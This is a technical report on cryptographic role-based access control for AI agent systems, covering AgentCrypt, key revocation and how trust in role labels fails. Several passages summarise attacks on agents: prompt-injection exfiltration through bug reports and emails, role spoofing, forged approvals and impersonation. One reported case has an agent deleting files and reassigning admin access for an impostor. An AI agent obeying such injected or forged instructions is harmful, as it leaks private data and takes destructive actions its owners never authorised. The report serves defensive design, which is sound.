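The pay rule shows that a job title can be too broad a basis for deciding who can decrypt a message. Encrypting salaries to the role "manager" would let every manager decrypt every salary. Each salary's policy has to specify the managers of that particular employee, so a manager with ten subordinates would need keys for ten policies.

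Two agents take part. The user agent acts for a person, and the database manager agent finds the data:

1. The person asks the user agent a question in ordinary language.
2. The user agent forwards the question to the database manager agent.
3. The database manager agent works out which cells it needs and calls a tool named "Fetch & Encrypt Data".
4. The tool reads the cells, encrypts each one under its own policy and returns only the ciphertexts.
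5. The database manager agent passes the ciphertexts to the user agent, which can decrypt them only if the person has the matching keys.

Karthikeyan and colleagues give the example of an HR agent that is meant to tell Alice the salary of her subordinate Aron. The assistant agent confuses the names and fetches Aaron's salary. Alice receives a ciphertext that only Aaron's manager can open, so she doesn't get her answer, but Aaron's salary stays private.

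The lender's fetching tool works the same way. The database manager agent still needs the column headings and the ID column in plain text to find the right cell. Even a list of IDs can be sensitive, for example in a table of customers under investigation for fraud, so the lender should use IDs that mean nothing to an outsider.

### Reading data inside a security wrapper

A model can't compare or summarise ciphertexts. At Level 3, the database manager agent therefore reads plain text, and a security wrapper records every cell that enters the model's context and encrypts everything the model sends out. If the model has read $x_1, \dots, x_n$, only those who may read all of them may read its output:

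$$\text{Readers}(\text{output}) = \text{Readers}(x_1) \cap \dots \cap \text{Readers}(x_n)$$

The wrapper counts everything the model has read because it can't determine which inputs influenced the answer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes tracing that influence inside a language model as an open challenge.

Karthikeyan and colleagues explain the rule with a question about salaries. Here it is with invented amounts, and with a manager, Dana, above Alice and Charlie:

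| Employee | Salary | Who may read it |
|---|---:|---|
| Alice | 90,000 | Alice, Dana |
| Bob | 70,000 | Bob, Alice, Dana |
| Charlie | 110,000 | Charlie, Dana |

Alice asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's salary if he doesn't. Without the rule, the agent returns 90,000, which is Alice's own salary and which she is allowed to see. But she now knows that Charlie earns more than 100,000. She can repeat the question with other thresholds and halve the range of his possible salaries each time. If she knows he earns less than 256,000, eight questions are enough to find his salary to within 1,000.

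With the rule, the wrapper records that the model has read all three salaries. Only Dana may read all three, so Alice can't open the answer.

Some other systems that label agents' data don't stop this leak. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that the confidentiality guarantee of one of them, FIDES, doesn't cover cases where secret data determines what the program does next. *SPA* (2026) covers these cases by making every step inside a conditional branch inherit the restrictions of the data in the condition. AgentCrypt gets the same protection more crudely, by counting the whole context.

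To encrypt for an intersection with plain IBE, the wrapper uses a combined name such as "PolicyA_AND_PolicyB", and the key authority gives the matching key only to agents authorised under both policies. The wrapper should always list the policies in the same order, because IBE would treat "PolicyB_AND_PolicyA" as a different name with a different key. Ten policies allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, so the key authority would have to create these keys on demand. Karthikeyan and colleagues mention ABE as an alternative, which would avoid the extra keys because ABE rules can express AND.

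### When too few agents can read the answer

Suppose an underwriter agent writes one summary of a credit report and a bank statement. Underwriters and compliance may read the credit report, while underwriters and intake agents may read the bank statement. Under the intersection rule, only underwriters can open the summary, so compliance can't check it, although that is their job.

The problem grows as an agent works, because everything it reads can shrink the group that may read what it writes. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Gregory, Domico and colleagues varied the structure of agent systems and found that the number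 of components and how tools were allocated mattered substantially, but that good design alone couldn't prevent the loss of usefulness. The lender can at least start each application in a fresh context, so that restrictions from one customer's documents don't carry over to the next.

Estimating which inputs the model actually used would help, but it weakens the guarantee. *Sightline* (2026) tested such a method on an agent running Qwen3-8B. The method removed 50% of the unnecessary labels but had misses in 3.9% of episodes. In AgentCrypt, a miss could mean that an answer based on Charlie's salary lost Charlie's restriction.

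Karthikeyan and colleagues relax the rule with approved tools instead. An approved tool is ordinary code that computes one function and attaches a policy that someone chose in advance for the result. In their example, a tool calculates revenue statistics for a sector and marks them as readable by authorised analysts. An agent can then compare one company's private figures with the sector, and the wrapper releases the comparison to anyone who may read both the company's figures and the statistics, even if they may not read the competitors' records.

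The person who approves a tool has to consider what readers already know. If a tool told Alice that the average of the three salaries is 90,000, she could subtract her own salary and Bob's from the total:

$$3 \times 90{,}000 - 90{,}000 - 70{,}000 = 110{,}000$$

That is Charlie's salary, revealed even though the encryption worked perfectly. Requiring a minimum group size helps, but two averages over groups that differ by one person can still reveal that person's salary. Karthikeyan and colleagues acknowledge that an answer reveals whatever can be inferred from it, and they suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to results. They consider its use in chats with language models an open problem, citing an attack that succeeded nearly half the time against Urania, a system that applies differential privacy to such chats.

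### What the security definition promises

The formal definition compares two worlds. In the real world, an adversary talks to an agent that can read the whole database. The adversary writes the agent's input and picks the random numbers the model uses to choose its words, so it can steer the model towards the worst possible output. The adversary can't change the wrapper or control the separate random numbers the wrapper uses for encryption.

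In the ideal world, a program called a simulator imitates the agent. The simulator can't read the database directly and has to ask a service that follows a simple rule:

$$F(i) = \begin{cases} D[i] & \text{if } i \in I \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $D[i]$ is the content of cell $i$, $I$ is the set of cells that the adversary may see, and $\bot$ is an error. The system is secure if the adversary can't tell which world it is in. When Alice is the adversary, the simulator never receives Charlie's salary, so its messages can't depend on the salary. If Alice can't distinguish the real agent's messages from the simulator's, the real messages can't reveal the salary either.

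This is a much stronger guarantee than a good score on a list of known attacks, because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Karthikeyan and colleagues state that their designs at all levels meet the definition, but they don't write out a proof. The set $I$ is fixed from the start, so the definition doesn't cover an agent that loses its role partway through.

Encrypting the answer isn't quite enough to meet the definition. A manipulated model could write a long answer if Charlie earns more than 100,000 and a short one if he doesn't. Alice couldn't decrypt the answer, but she could infer from its length which is true. The paper's appendix therefore requires the wrapper to check the final recipient's permissions and block the output if the model has read anything the recipient isn't allowed to see. In another passage, the wrapper refuses earlier, when the model tries to fetch Charlie's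 salary.

Refusing the model's request to fetch the salary is safer than blocking its output later. A model that has read the salary can vary how long it runs before the wrapper blocks its output, and that delay could also carry information. But early refusal requires the wrapper to identify who will receive the answer, which is harder when the answer passes through several agents.

### Results with AI agents

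Karthikeyan and colleagues ran AgentCrypt in Google's Agent Development Kit, using A2A to carry messages, and repeated some of the experiments in LangGraph, another framework for building agents. All the data was synthetic. GPT-4o drafted scenarios based on privacy laws such as HIPAA, which covers medical data in the United States, and the EU's GDPR, and people checked the drafts. In one scenario, a participant in a clinical trial asks for the lowest compliance rate in the trial, and the agent should answer 63.61. In another, the same participant asks who had the lowest test score, and the agent should give no answer.

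In 144 ordinary scenarios, the agents chose the wrong database in 5.5% of cases, the wrong part of the data in 1.4% and the wrong tool in 4.0%. Another 3.5% ended in runtime errors, mostly because agents repeated the same step until they reached a limit. If no scenario failed in two ways, 14.4% of them failed in total. Many mistakes came from similar names, such as EMP001 and EMPLOYEE001, or a "Balance" column in both the loan and the account database. With the databases split between two agents, the agents still chose the wrong database in about 8% of scenarios.

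A further 338 scenarios were harder. The paper groups them as attacks, although some, such as a mix-up between two patients, don't need an attacker:

| Scenario | Number | Agents acted correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| A conditional question like Alice's | 40 | 100% |
| One user asks for another's history | 74 | 98.6% |
| Agent uses an old code repository from memory | 18 | 67.4% |
| Agent sends code to the wrong repository | 22 | 61.3% |
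| Agent misses something it should redact | 26 | 58.7% |
| Agent gives advice meant for another patient | 28 | 52.1% |
| Agent confuses records with similar names | 48 | 51.2% |
| Agent sends data to the wrong recipient in a four-hop chain | 36 | 48.2% |
| Agent reveals extra details while scheduling or negotiating | 34 | 10% |
| Re-created real-world data theft | 12 | 0% |

Karthikeyan and colleagues report no leaks in any scenario, ordinary or hard. They report that the agents acted correctly in 84% of 914 scenarios, but this total appears to count the 144 ordinary ones four times, once for each type of error. In the 338 harder scenarios, the agents acted correctly only 63% of the time on average. The paper doesn't name the model that ran the agents, so it's hard to tell from these rates how often a current model would make the same mistakes.

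The 12 data thefts best illustrate what the wrapper adds. Some copied an attack on GitHub users, in which an attacker hides instructions in a public bug report. A developer's AI assistant reads the report, looks up the names of the developer's private code repositories and publishes them. Others copied an attack on the email assistant Superhuman AI, in which a malicious email leads the assistant to put private data into an image link that sends the data to the attacker's server. The agents acted correctly in none of the 12 scenarios, so only the code around them could keep the data private.

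### The compliance agent that let questions through

One experiment placed a compliance agent between the user's agent and the agent with the data. It had to log requests and reject forbidden ones. It had its own keys, so it decrypted each answer before a second wrapper encrypted the answer for the next agent.

The compliance agent reliably rejected requests in which one person asked for another's records. But it allowed questions about who had the highest or lowest value, such as which student scored lowest, even though its instructions explicitly described such questions as privacy violations.

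Karthikeyan and colleagues still count privacy as 100% in this experiment. That is consistent if the wrapper encrypted each answer for those who may see every student's score, because an ordinary student couldn't open it. However, in the same group of experiments, they encrypt general statistics, such as the class average, under a policy that applies to everyone. If they also used that policy for the ranking answers, any student could read who came last. They don't say which policy they used for those answers.

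The lender shouldn't rely on a language model to reject forbidden questions. A compliance agent can still help spot suspicious requests, but it can do much of this work from the questions alone, and giving it keys would let one more agent read the encrypted messages.

### Calculating without decrypting

AgentCrypt can use fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) at Level 3 for data that even the database manager agent must not read. FHE lets a computer calculate with encrypted values and produce an encrypted result without decrypting either.

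FHE is slow for anything that involves comparisons. On a rented server with four virtual processors, sorting 50 encrypted numbers took about 150 seconds. The method compares the numbers with one another, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the comparisons. A different FHE scheme was about ten times slower on a list of 64. The lender could use FHE to add up debts in a nightly report, but an underwriter agent couldn't use it to read a credit report, because the model needs the unencrypted text.

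FHE doesn't remove the need for a wrapper either. The computing agent has a set of switching keys, each of which converts an encrypted result so that a particular user can decrypt it. The wrapper has to choose the key, because a manipulated model could choose one that lets Alice decrypt Charlie's salary.

### What "100% privacy" depends on

The claim of 100% privacy is mainly about the design. If a tool encrypts each cell before the model receives it, the model can't reveal the content, however badly it behaves. The tests show that the software did what the design requires in these scenarios, which is useful evidence but far from a guarantee. Even with 482 independent, randomly chosen scenarios, zero leaks would only show with 95% confidence that the true leak rate is below about 0.6%, and attackers don't choose their attacks at random. Karthikeyan and colleagues similarly argue that a perfect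 benchmark score is weak evidence of how a system would handle a carefully designed attack. They also didn't report running the same scenarios without the wrapper, so the number of leaks it prevented is unknown.

The design protects only data with a policy tag. Karthikeyan and colleagues removed tags from some cells in ten databases and sent 120 queries for the untagged cells. The system stopped with an error every time and returned no data. This is the right behaviour for a missing tag, but AgentCrypt enforces a wrong tag as strictly as a correct one. Tagging is also much easier in a database than in a contract or an email, where someone has to mark each sensitive passage beforehand.

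The wrapper must also control every channel through which data can leave the agent. At the lender, these include messages, web requests, tool calls, log files and long-term memory. If an engineer adds a debugging tool that writes the model's context to an unprotected log, that data bypasses AgentCrypt even though the encryption is intact.

Finally, the definition covers the agent that manages the database but not the agent that receives the answer. Once an underwriter agent decrypts a credit report, the report is plain text in that agent's context. The underwriter's wrapper must store the report's policy and apply the intersection rule to whatever the agent writes next. Otherwise, a manipulated underwriter could send the report to an outsider.

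### Keeping keys away from the model

Karthikeyan and colleagues have the key authority give a combined key only to an agent authorised under every policy in the name, but they don't specify who decides on those authorisations, who runs the authority, or where agents store their keys. To identify the recipient, they suggest certificates from a trusted identity provider and a type of OAuth token that works only with the holder's private key. The lender's role credentials already identify the recipient. All agents that satisfy the same policy share one key, as they do whenever IBE encrypts to a role name.

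In the experiment with two sets of databases, the person gives both their public and their secret key to the user-facing agent, which decrypts the answer with the secret key. The paper doesn't explain whether the secret key enters the model's context. If it does, a prompt injection could make the agent reveal the key, and whoever obtained it could decrypt everything encrypted under that policy, not just one answer.

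The lender should therefore give the model a tool that opens a message by its number. The wrapper then opens and checks the message, as it did for agent 21, and returns only the text. No tool should accept or return a key, and error messages and logs must not contain keys. The wrapper should also run as a separate process under its own user account, because many agents can run code, and an agent that shares an account with its wrapper could open the key file.

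## Removing an agent from a role and changing keys

Keeping keys out of the language model protects them while an agent works, but agents also leave their roles. The lender may retire agent 14 because a newer underwriter program has replaced it, or cut it off because someone may have manipulated it. Revocation means ending an agent's ability to read messages sent to a role, and it raises three separate questions:

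- Can agent 14 read messages that senders encrypt after its removal?
- Can it read older messages that the broker still stores?
- Can the agent that replaces it read messages from before it joined?

The lender wants the answers to be no, no and yes. The third answer could be different for another role. A new underwriter has to open the reports waiting in the queue, but an agent that joins a fraud team may have no reason to read closed cases.

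The answers below follow from who has which key, so they apply to AI agents as well as people. The middle column assumes the former holder can still get a copy of the encrypted message.

| Method | Former holder reads new messages? | Former holder reads stored ones? | New holder reads earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key wrapped for each holder | No, once the directory drops it | Yes, those wrapped for it | No, unless someone re-wraps them |
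| Shared role key | Yes, until the key changes | Yes | Yes, with the old key |
| Gatekeeper | No, once the key server refuses it | Only those it opened before | Yes |
| MLS group | No, after the Commit that removes it | Only with keys it should have deleted | No |
| IBE to a role name with a date | Yes, until the date changes | Yes, for dates whose keys it has | Yes, if the key authority issues old keys |
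| ABE | Yes, until the authority changes the attribute | Yes | Yes |
| RBE with a revocation list | No, if the sender lists it | Yes | Yes |

The gatekeeper comes closest to what the lender wants. Its one exception is the reports that agent 14 has already opened, and every other method has the same exception.

### What removal can't undo

Changing keys cannot erase the text of a report that agent 14 has already decrypted. The text may be in the agent's context, its long-term memory, its logs or a message it wrote to another agent. The agent may also have kept the content key. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, so the keys to a million messages fit in 32 megabytes.

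Re-encrypting stored messages therefore keeps out only a former holder that can still get the encrypted copies but never saved the text or the content keys. It also fails if anyone kept a copy from before the re-encryption, such as in a backup of the broker's queue.

### Ways to shut an agent out

A gatekeeper that holds the role key can remove an agent from a role by refusing its requests. Chadwick and colleagues wanted a person to lose access to the role's mailbox as soon as a manager took the role away, without anyone having to reconfigure anything. The role key stays the same because no role holder ever had it. When someone sends messages from a role in their email design, the gatekeeper checks the sender's role certificate only once per session. This would be risky for agents because an agent may keep a connection open for weeks, while an office worker logs out in the evening. The lender's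 key server should therefore check the credential and the revocation list at every request.

Short epochs limit how long a key works. With IBE, the lender can add the date to the role name, as in "lender/underwriter/2026-12-05". Each date has its own decryption key, so the key authority can shut agent 14 out by refusing to give it tomorrow's key. Senders don't need to be notified because they can work out the new name from the date. However, agent 14 still has today's key and can decrypt reports sent before midnight. If a report is sent at 23:55 and an underwriter opens it at 00:10, the underwriter needs the previous day's key. The key authority should release that key only to an agent that holds the role at 00:10.

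In an MLS group, a member removes agent 14 with a Commit, and the next epoch's keys exclude it. Old messages stay unreadable if the agent's software deleted the keys it had already used. *Persistence of Group Data*, part of the manual for the open-source MLS implementation OpenMLS, explains that the software often deletes such keys so that a later break-in doesn't expose past messages, but that this works only if the underlying storage deletes them too. An operator who takes hourly snapshots of an agent's disk would keep keys that OpenMLS had since deleted.

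In SLIM, the MLS-based system for AI agents, an agent that goes offline remains a member of the group. Muscariello and colleagues specify that it can rejoin later, with updated keys if the group has moved to a new epoch. This helps after a network failure. But if an underwriter crashes and the lender starts another in its place, the crashed one stays in the group until the moderator removes it, and its saved session state could still be used to rejoin.

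Finally, the sender can include a revocation list in the message. In *Provably Secure Role-Based Encryption with Revocation Mechanism*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2011) give every user a separate key and a public label. The sender encrypts to a role and lists the users who have keys for that role but must not be able to decrypt the message. Nobody else needs a new key. But the ciphertext grows with the number of revoked users, and Sultan and colleagues object that the sender must know all of them before encrypting. The method suits a large role that few members leave. If the lender replaced 50 underwriters a day, the list would reach 1,500 names after a month, and a list of the six agents that may read the message would be far shorter.

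### Fifty replacements a day

Suppose the lender replaces 50 underwriters a day, mostly because programs restart, and the six current underwriters share one role key. If the lender changes the key at every replacement, it has to deliver a new key to six agents 50 times a day, for a total of 300 deliveries.

With a daily epoch, one renewal delivers the new key to six holders. The 50 newcomers also need the current key when they start, so the total is 56 deliveries.

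| When the key changes | Key deliveries a day | How long a removed agent may keep reading |
|---|---:|---|
| At every replacement | 50 × 6 = 300 | Until senders use the new key |
| Every hour | 24 × 6 + 50 = 194 | Up to 1 hour |
| Every day | 6 + 50 = 56 | Up to 24 hours |

The daily epoch saves 244 deliveries, but many removed agents keep a working key. If the replacements are spread evenly over the day, an average of 25 removed agents have one, and by midnight 50 do, compared with six current underwriters. With epochs shorter than about 35 minutes, scheduled renewal takes more deliveries than changing the key at every replacement, and removed agents can still use their key until the next renewal.

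For six holders, 300 short messages a day are a negligible load, so the lender should change the key at every replacement. At the same turnover rate, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of holders. A role with 600 holders would have 5,000 replacements a day, each requiring 600 messages, or 3 million in all. A large role could change its key once a day to cover routine restarts, in which the security wrapper deletes its keys before it stops, and change it immediately if someone may have stolen it.

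A gatekeeper needs none of these deliveries, because the key server only has to refuse the agents that have left.

### What removal costs when the data is stored

Removing an agent from a role is easier to handle for new messages than for stored data. In *On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies*, Garrison, Shull and colleagues (2016) studied in detail how much work removal takes when a role also has access to stored data. They studied people sharing files through a cloud provider, not AI agents. The provider stores the files and checks signatures before it accepts a changed file, but it must not be able to read them.

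Access follows the simplest role-based model, with one list of who holds which role and another of what each role may do. Garrison and colleagues enforced it with two layers of keys. Every file has its own symmetric key, which an administrator encrypts to each role that may open the file. Every role has a role key, which the administrator encrypts to each holder. The name of a role includes a version number, such as (underwriter, 7). To remove someone from the role, the administrator takes three steps:

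1. Create keys for (underwriter, 8) and encrypt them to everyone who remains in the role.
2. Take all the file keys encrypted to version 7 and encrypt them to version 8 instead.
3. Create a new key for every file that the role may open, and encrypt it to every role with access to that file.

The third step is necessary because the removed person may have saved the old file keys. The files must then be re-encrypted with the new keys. With immediate re-encryption, the administrator downloads, decrypts, re-encrypts and uploads every file right away. Garrison and colleagues chose delayed re-encryption, in which the next person to edit a file encrypts it with the new key. This takes much less work, but a removed person who saved the old key can still read the file until that edit.

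Even with the delay, removing one person from role $r$ requires this many public-key encryptions, where the sum runs over all files $f$ that the role may open:

$$|\text{users}(r)| + \sum_{f} \bigl(\text{versions}(f) + |\text{roles}(f)|\bigr)$$

Here $\text{versions}(f)$ is the number of keys the file has had, and $\text{roles}(f)$ is the set of roles that may open it. The three terms correspond to the three steps.

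### The simulation and its results

Garrison and colleagues took their starting points from six real access-control systems:

| Source of the data | Users | Permissions | Roles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lotus Domino server | 79 | 231 | 20 |
| Cisco firewalls | 35 | 3,046 | 34 |
| Network reachability, first set | 365 | 709 | 60 |
| Network reachability, second set | 325 | 590 | 10 |
| US veterans' healthcare | 46 | 46 | 13 |
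| University | 493 | 56 | 16 |

For each one, they simulated a month of administration 100 times. Administrators made between 0.6 and 2.2 random changes a day, depending on the number of users, and between 0% and 30% of the changes took access away.

Removing one user from a role required hundreds or thousands of encryptions on average, while taking one permission away from a role required only several. Even when just 5–10% of changes were removals, those removals often required thousands of encryptions a month. One removal usually took more than 2 seconds of computing on a workstation, and for some of the systems it often took more than 20. Ordinary public keys required no less computing than IBE.

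On average, a removal meant that about 10 files needed new keys at the university, and tens or hundreds did in most of the other systems. In the two network systems, the average file needed a new key several times a month. Re-encrypting the files immediately would have increased the number of file encryptions by less than 1% at the university but by 63% in the Cisco system.

Garrison and colleagues conclude that the overhead is "likely prohibitive" wherever roles change even slightly, and they expect ABE to be worse. In key-policy ABE, for example, revoking one key requires re-encrypting every message the key could open and issuing new keys to everyone whose rules use the same attributes.

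The computing times alone don't justify the word "prohibitive". At the highest rates in the simulation, the largest system would remove users from roles about 14 times a month, which would take less than five minutes of computing even at 20 seconds per removal. The conclusion depends more on what the simulation left out, including moving the files, storing the extra keys and keeping people from editing a file during the change.

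### Which agent data behaves like files

Most of this work is unnecessary when messages are short-lived. If the broker deletes each report once an underwriter has read it, the lender has no archive to re-encrypt. The lender needs only the first of the three steps, which takes about six encryptions, and a way for newcomers to open the few reports still waiting.

Shared agent memory and message logs are much more like files, because many agents read them and they last for months. The result therefore applies to them too, and the problem is worse because agents come and go far more often than staff. The lender replaces 50 agents a day, about 100 times the simulation's rate of 14 a month. Also, nobody edits a log entry or an old credit report, so delayed re-encryption never happens and the old keys work forever.

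Suppose the lender stores 1,000 reports, each open to two roles. By the formula, the first removal takes

$$6 + 1{,}000 \times (1 + 2) = 3{,}006$$

encryptions, or about 21 seconds with the fastest schemes that Garrison and colleagues costed. Every removal also gives each report another key, which the next removal has to re-encrypt. The fiftieth takes 52,006 encryptions, and the whole day takes about 1.4 million, or three hours of computing. The lender can avoid most of this by leaving out the third step for records that never change, since a new file key protects only future edits. That cuts the day's total to 50,300.

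An organisation can also avoid the problem altogether. Garrison and colleagues suggest running an internal server that checks each request and decrypts files for authorised readers. The cloud then stores only encrypted files, and removing a reader only requires changing an ordinary access list. The gatekeeper applies the same idea to messages. It is a better choice than a server that decrypts everything because its key server never receives the body of a message.

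### Whether a better scheme could avoid the cost

Liu, Michalas and Warinschi (2022) examined this result in *Cryptographic Role-Based Access Control, Reconsidered* and proved that part of the overhead is unavoidable. In their model, everyone can download the encrypted files and no server checks who reads them. They show that removing a reader requires changing either the stored files or the secrets of the people who write them.

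In the proof, a removed reader keeps all their old keys and ignores every update. If the files and the writers' secrets stay the same, the writers encrypt new content as before, and the old keys still open it. The theorem doesn't specify how much the files or secrets must change, and it doesn't apply to a gatekeeper, which checks every reader.

Liu and colleagues also note that someone who has just received permission for a file may have saved encrypted copies of its earlier versions, which the new key may also open. They call protection against this "past confidentiality" and say that several published systems, including the one by Garrison and colleagues, have the problem. For the lender, it would matter if an underwriter had deleted a customer's medical details from a shared note before a new agent joined.

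*Crypt-DAC* (Qi and Zheng, 2021) makes immediate re-encryption much faster by having the cloud do it. Each time a user is removed, the administrator sends the cloud a new key, and the cloud uses it to add a layer of encryption over the existing ones. The innermost layer prevents the cloud from reading the file, and removed users can't get past the outermost one. For 200 files of 100 megabytes each, the administrator's part took about 50 seconds, compared with 1,129 minutes for downloading and re-encrypting everything. Delayed re-encryption was about as quick as *Crypt-DAC*, but it lets removed users read the files until the next edit.

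Readers have to remove every layer, and 15 layers added 7.2% to the reading time. To avoid handing out a long list of keys, Qi and Zheng use key rotation, in which anyone with the newest key can compute all the earlier ones but not the next one. This would suit the lender's queue, because a new underwriter could open everything waiting there with one key. However, every new holder can also read the whole history.

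The scheme depends on the cloud provider being honest. If the provider keeps a copy from before the last layer of encryption was added and gives it to a removed user, the user can open it with their old keys. Qi and Zheng call this an open problem. A lender that encrypts its messages because it doesn't trust its broker should hesitate to rely on that broker to revoke access.

*IBBE-SGX* (2018) speeds up key changes by managing group keys in a protected area of Intel processors, which made membership changes about 16 times faster than with ordinary hybrid encryption. *Group Key Progression* (Backendal, Balbás and Haller, 2026) addresses file-sharing services that keep using the same keys after someone leaves, so that only the server's access controls keep the former member out. In its design, Grappa, members agree on a new key for each epoch, as in MLS, but can keep access to stored data without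 saving a long list of old keys. All of these schemes are for people sharing data, and none of the evidence comes from AI agents.

### A planned removal

When the lender retires agent 14 on schedule, it has no reason to suspect the agent and can let it finish its work:

1. The orchestrator stops assigning files to agent 14 and gives its unfinished ones to another underwriter.
2. The role authority withdraws its approval, stops issuing role credentials to the agent and puts the current one on the revocation list. The entry can come off the list when the credential expires.
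3. The lender changes whatever keys the method requires. A gatekeeper needs no change. With a shared role key, the remaining holders get a new key and every sender switches to it. With MLS, a member removes the agent from each of its groups. With dated role names, the lender can wait for the next epoch.
4. The lender decides about stored data. If it controls the agent's machine and can delete everything there, it can usually leave the archive as it is.
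5. An engineer shuts the agent down and deletes its private keys, saved context and memory, including any backups.
6. The lender confirms the removal by testing it. Just before step 5, an engineer uses agent 14's credential to request a key, which every copy of the key server should refuse. With a shared role key, the engineer also sends a harmless test message to the underwriters and checks that the old key can't open it.

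The test matters because several changes have to take effect in different places. If one fetching tool still has the old public key in its cache, it will keep encrypting reports with that key, so agent 14 will still be able to read them, and nobody will see an error.

### A suspected compromise

If someone may have manipulated agent 14 or stolen its keys, the lender must first cut the agent off. The lender must also assume that the problem began before anyone noticed it.

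1. The key server blocks the agent's public key at once, and the lender cuts the agent's network connections from outside. Nobody waits for a credential to expire or an epoch to end, or warns the agent.
2. The role authority revokes everything that came from the agent, including the credentials of its sub-agents and any permissions it delegated.
3. The lender replaces every role key that the agent had and removes it from all its MLS groups.
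4. An investigator copies the agent's memory and logs to isolated storage before anyone deletes them. The copy needs the same protection as the credit reports, because it probably contains some.
5. The auditor uses the key server's log to list every report that the agent opened since the last time the lender could be sure of it. The lender treats all of them as disclosed.
6. If the agent had a shared role key, the lender re-encrypts the stored messages that the key could open. With no record of which ones the agent read, it also has to treat all of them as possibly disclosed.
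7. The lender runs the same tests as in a planned removal, this time with a copy of the old keys in an isolated environment.

With MLS, a member can also replace its own keys and stay in the group. *Continuous Group-Key Agreement* (Auerbach, Cueto Noval and colleagues, 2025) gives recovery from a break-in as one of the two reasons why such groups change keys often. Replacing keys works if an attacker copied the old ones but no longer has access to the agent. It doesn't help if a prompt injection still controls the agent, because the agent receives the new keys too.

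The replacement for agent 14 should start with new keys and an empty memory. If the lender restores the old memory to save time, it may also restore the instructions used to manipulate agent 14. The role authority would then have given a valid new credential to an agent with the same problem.

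## How trust in role labels goes wrong

Revocation helps once the lender knows something is wrong with an agent. In most of the failures below, every key is where it should be according to the lender's records, but a credit report still reaches the wrong reader.

With role-based encryption, an intake agent can't read an underwriter's messages just by calling itself an underwriter, because it doesn't have the key. The lender still has to trust whoever assigns roles, hands out keys and tags each piece of data with the roles that may read it. An attacker who can't break the encryption will try to mislead one of these parties, or an agent that already has a key.

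### False claims that other agents believe

A role label is still dangerous when an agent with a key acts on it. For example, an intake agent can't open a credit report, but it can falsely tell an underwriter that it works for compliance and needs a summary. Traditional distributed systems establish identity with cryptography, whereas agents often infer it from the conversation and role descriptions, according to the literature review *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

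*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which a person changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel they had been using, the agent compared user IDs and refused. In a different channel, it accepted the name without checking the ID and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and reassign administrator access. A role authority that left enrolment to a language model could fail in the same way, by checking identity only some of the time.

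In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built 50 impersonation tests for teams of four agents. Each test adds a sentence claiming that someone in authority asked for a harmful action. They found the teams highly vulnerable across these and five other kinds of attack. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) cites a different study in which attacks that exploited trust between agents succeeded 82.4% of the time, twice the rate for instructions injected directly.

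How often a forgery succeeds depends heavily on the type of forgery and the model. *SudoBench* (2026) inserted a false line into a document. The line either named a trusted colleague as the source or stated that the session had an extra permission. Models followed the forgery in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, while DeepSeek V3.2 accepted the false permission in 9 of 15 runs. These were the simplest forgeries, and zero successes in 15 runs are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 18.1%.

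Forging a message's position in the conversation, for example by making outside text look like the user's own request, worked far better. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), this succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%).

Teaching models to recognise false titles wouldn't be enough. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) placed file-deletion requests in agents' stored memory. All ten tested model services carried out a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority.

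### Why a signature isn't a permission

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested forged approvals in a chain of four agents, in which a validator approves actions and an executor carries them out. They replaced the validator with a compromised program that approved everything. All the unsafe actions went ahead when there were no further checks, but none did when the executor required a signed approval and also compared the action with a separate policy.

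Safin and colleagues then gave the attacker the signing secret. Signed approvals alone stopped no unsafe actions, while the separate policy still stopped all of them. A signature shows where an approval came from, but someone still has to decide whether that source may approve the action. In the main tests, the policy came from the same answers used for grading, but a hand-written policy gave the same protection.

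A forged approval can make the validator refuse legitimate actions even when the validator does not accept the forgery. In a second attack, the validator read a summary of a document containing a forged approval. It approved no unsafe actions but refused 49.1% of the legitimate ones. When an additional call to the same model removed claims of approval beforehand, these refusals fell to 7.4%. The validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe actions, but the executor's checks blocked them.

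Agent cards have the same limitation, since a correctly signed card can still contain false claims about what an agent does. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) tested language models as screeners of manipulated cards. On 260 synthetic cards, the nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the security problems. The best screener caught 97.0% of attacks inserted into real cards, with 1.7% false alarms. Such screening is useful for choosing outside suppliers, but it is not a basis for releasing a key.

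Even a proven identity can mislead a model. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) gave orchestrators four subagents, one of which had a risky goal, and varied the identity labels they saw. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the labels correctly showed which subagents came from its own model family, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. In the paper's worked examples, the set of models changed along with the labels, so the labels may not explain the whole rise.

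Mao and colleagues then tried two remedies with one orchestrator in three software frameworks. Hiding the identities improved 20 of 24 measurements, although the final harm score rose slightly in two frameworks. Proving that the identities were genuine made the label more persuasive without improving the subagent's advice, and the harm score rose in all three frameworks, in one case from 17.6 to 24.1.

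These labels described model families, not jobs, but the same lesson applies to the lender's roles. The security wrapper should check the role credential and leave titles such as "senior underwriter" out of the text that the model reads. The key server and role authority should run ordinary code that ignores such claims. Attempts to use a false label will then appear in the key server's log as requests without a valid credential, but a false claim that persuades an underwriter to forward text won't appear there, because the underwriter's own request is valid.

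### Role holders that follow the wrong instructions

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. For example, a phone app without permission to see the user's location might get it through the settings app.

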